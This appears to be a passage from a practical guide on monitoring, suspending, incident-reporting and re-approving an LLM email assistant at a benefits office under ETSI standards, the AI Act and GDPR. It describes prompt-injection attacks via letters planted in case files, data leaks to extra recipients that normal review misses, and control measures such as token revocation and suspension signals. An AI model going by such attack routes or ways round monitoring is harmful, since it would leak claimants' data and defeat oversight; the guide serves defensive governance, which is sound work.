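ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how an organisation can replace occasional audits with automated checks. The organisation first turns each requirement into something a program can measure, with a limit and a schedule. Interested parties approve this method at the start, and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. The program then collects evidence, compares it with the limits and updates the system's conformity status. If a result exceeds its limit, the organisation must revoke or adjust that status. The AI Act doesn't require this method, though ETSI expects future European standards to require continuous assessment.

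In one worked example, similar to the benefits assistant, a fictional company's assistant summarises support tickets and drafts replies. Every week, and whenever the company deploys a new version, a program searches samples of the assistant's output and logs for personal details. The search may flag up to 0.5% of outputs and log entries, a limit set partly to allow for false alarms. The measured rate is 0.3%, so the assistant passes.

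The benefits office couldn't adopt this check unchanged. If it sent 1,000 replies a day, a limit of 0.5% would allow five leaks a day, but the director's conditions require the team leader to switch the assistant off after one. Many replies also properly contain the claimant's own details, so the program would have to compare those details with the case the session was allowed to open. And if nobody attacked the assistant that week, a low rate would not be evidence that it resists attacks. The office could add a weekly run of known attacks, but a pass would show only that those attacks still fail.

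In another example, a sales forecasting model exceeds its limit for data drift, meaning that current data differ too much from the training data. The model becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain it. Nothing in the example requires the company to stop using the forecasts in the meantime. Continued use may be acceptable when the worst result is too much stock in a warehouse, but not when a system may be leaking case files.

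### What to log and when to suspend a permission

ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. For each email, the office should record:

- the sender, and how the software identified them;
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the connecting software;
- the documents the model read and the functions it called;
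- every request the database refused;
- the final reply, its actual recipients and any outgoing web requests;
- the clerk's decision.

The logs contain private data too, so the office has to restrict access to them and eventually delete them. The company in the ticket example keeps its evidence for 180 days. The benefits office may need to keep its logs longer, because a letter planted in January might not take effect until September.

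EN 304 223 doesn't specify which signals should make an operator suspend a permission. The benefits office could start with these:

| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| A reply contains another person's details | Switch the assistant off |
| A session requests something outside its own case | End the session and pass the email to a clerk. If it happens in several sessions, suspend all record lookups |
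| A response comes from an unapproved model version | Discard it and suspend record lookups |
| A draft tries to contact an outside address | Block the request and stop showing drafts to clerks |
| The logs stop arriving | Suspend record lookups until they return |

Software can carry out most of these responses immediately, which matters at night. But if one strange email could shut down the whole assistant, an attacker could easily stop the service. So a suspicious session should lose its own access first, while the others continue.

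### Switching off and restoring the assistant

Staff switch the assistant off by canceling its access tokens at the mail server and the database, because a hijacked model may not follow an instruction to stop. They also hold any unsent replies, and clerks take over the inbox.

Before repairing anything, staff save the logs, the suspicious emails and a copy of the search index. They then restore the last approved versions of the instructions, software and settings, and replace all passwords. These steps would not remove a planted letter, because it is in a case file rather than the software. To find it, staff use the logs to identify which files the affected sessions read, and search those files.

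ETSI requires operators to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans, but only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. With a closed model, this may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the approved version. The recovery plan therefore has to provide for enough clerks to answer the email by hand.

### When the office must report an incident

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider finds that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the limit is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement. Before informing the authorities, the provider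 may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, which is another reason to save the evidence first.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If an attacker poisoned the fraud model so that it blocked payments to people with foreign names, the provider would probably have to report it. When this duty begins is less clear, because Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as this one until December 2027. The provider should ask the authority whether it expects reports before then.

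The email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the General Data Protection Regulation already applies to it. If the assistant leaks a claimant's record, the office normally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority. The office must also tell the claimant if the leak is likely to put her at high risk.

The office should also keep its own record of failed attacks. CEN-CENELEC's draft counts an event as a cybersecurity incident if it could have compromised the system, even if it did no damage. Ten blocked requests for other people's files may not have to be reported, but they suggest that someone is probing the system for weaknesses.

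### Attacks that monitoring misses

A successful attack can leave the assistant's visible reply looking normal, as one of the red-teaming competitions showed. If the assistant answers a claimant correctly but also sends her file to someone else, she has no reason to complain. Complaints, satisfaction surveys and a clerk's reading of the draft would miss the disclosure. The mail server's log would list the extra recipient, provided the message went through the office's server and not the supplier's.

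An attack that uses only permitted actions is harder to detect. If a planted letter makes the assistant give a wrong deadline, the log shows the right claimant, the right case and an ordinary reply. A program can compare the dates and amounts in replies with the case system, but it can't check every piece of advice. Someone could read a random sample of replies alongside the case files each week, but if a planted letter affects one reply in 10,000, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including an affected reply.

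### The supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier announces in January 2027 that it will withdraw the assistant's model on 26 February and offers a newer one. The supplier says the new model resists prompt injection better, which may well be true. It also gives customers early access under a fixed version name, as ETSI recommends, so the reviewers can test the new model on their isolated copy while the old one still serves claimants.

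The map of attack paths and the acceptance criteria remain valid. So does the restriction on record lookups, because the database enforces it whatever the model requests. As long as the code and permissions stay the same and the software identifies senders correctly, the new model can't use the lookup function to open a second claimant's record. But the new model may call functions in a slightly different format, and the contractor may loosen the code to accept that format. The reviewers therefore compare the code with the approved version and rerun the program that stands in for the model.

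The restriction doesn't guarantee that the assistant gives correct advice, ignores instructions in the claimant's own file or keeps its hidden instructions secret. The reviewers have to test all of this again. They also repeat the overload tests, since the new model may use more tokens per email. Known attacks come first, followed by new ones written for this model. The main results are:

| Test | Old model | New model |
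|---|---|---|
| Program in place of the model requests other people's records | Database refused every request | Database refused every request |
| Stranger's email seeks another claimant's record | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Planted letter causes a wrong deadline | 0 of 300 | 4 of 300 |
| Ordinary emails answered correctly | 96% | 98% |

The new model does better at ordinary work but fails the criterion for deadlines. Four of 300 attempts succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, and the office allows 1%. All four successes came from newly written letters, so the old model may be just as weak. The reviewers try the same letters on the old model while it is still available. If they also work on the old model, the director has to reconsider its current approval as well.

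She approves the new model and keeps the condition that a clerk checks every date before a reply about a case goes out. The contractor also adds code that compares the dates in each draft with the case system. Before the switch, the office tells the clerks and claimants about the new model, because ETSI requires operators to inform users before updating a model.

Until she signs, the team leader may keep the old model running under the existing approval. Neither the contractor nor the project manager may connect the new model to the live inbox. If the review isn't finished by 26 February, either clerks take over or the director can temporarily approve the new model for general questions only, without access to records. This temporary setup is also a new configuration, so it needs its own short test.

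If the supplier withdrew the old model because of a serious security flaw, keeping it for another month could be riskier than switching early. The director could suspend record lookups at once, move to the new model after a regression test, and complete the rest of the review by a fixed date. Any clerk on duty may switch the assistant off, but only the director may allow it to open case records again.
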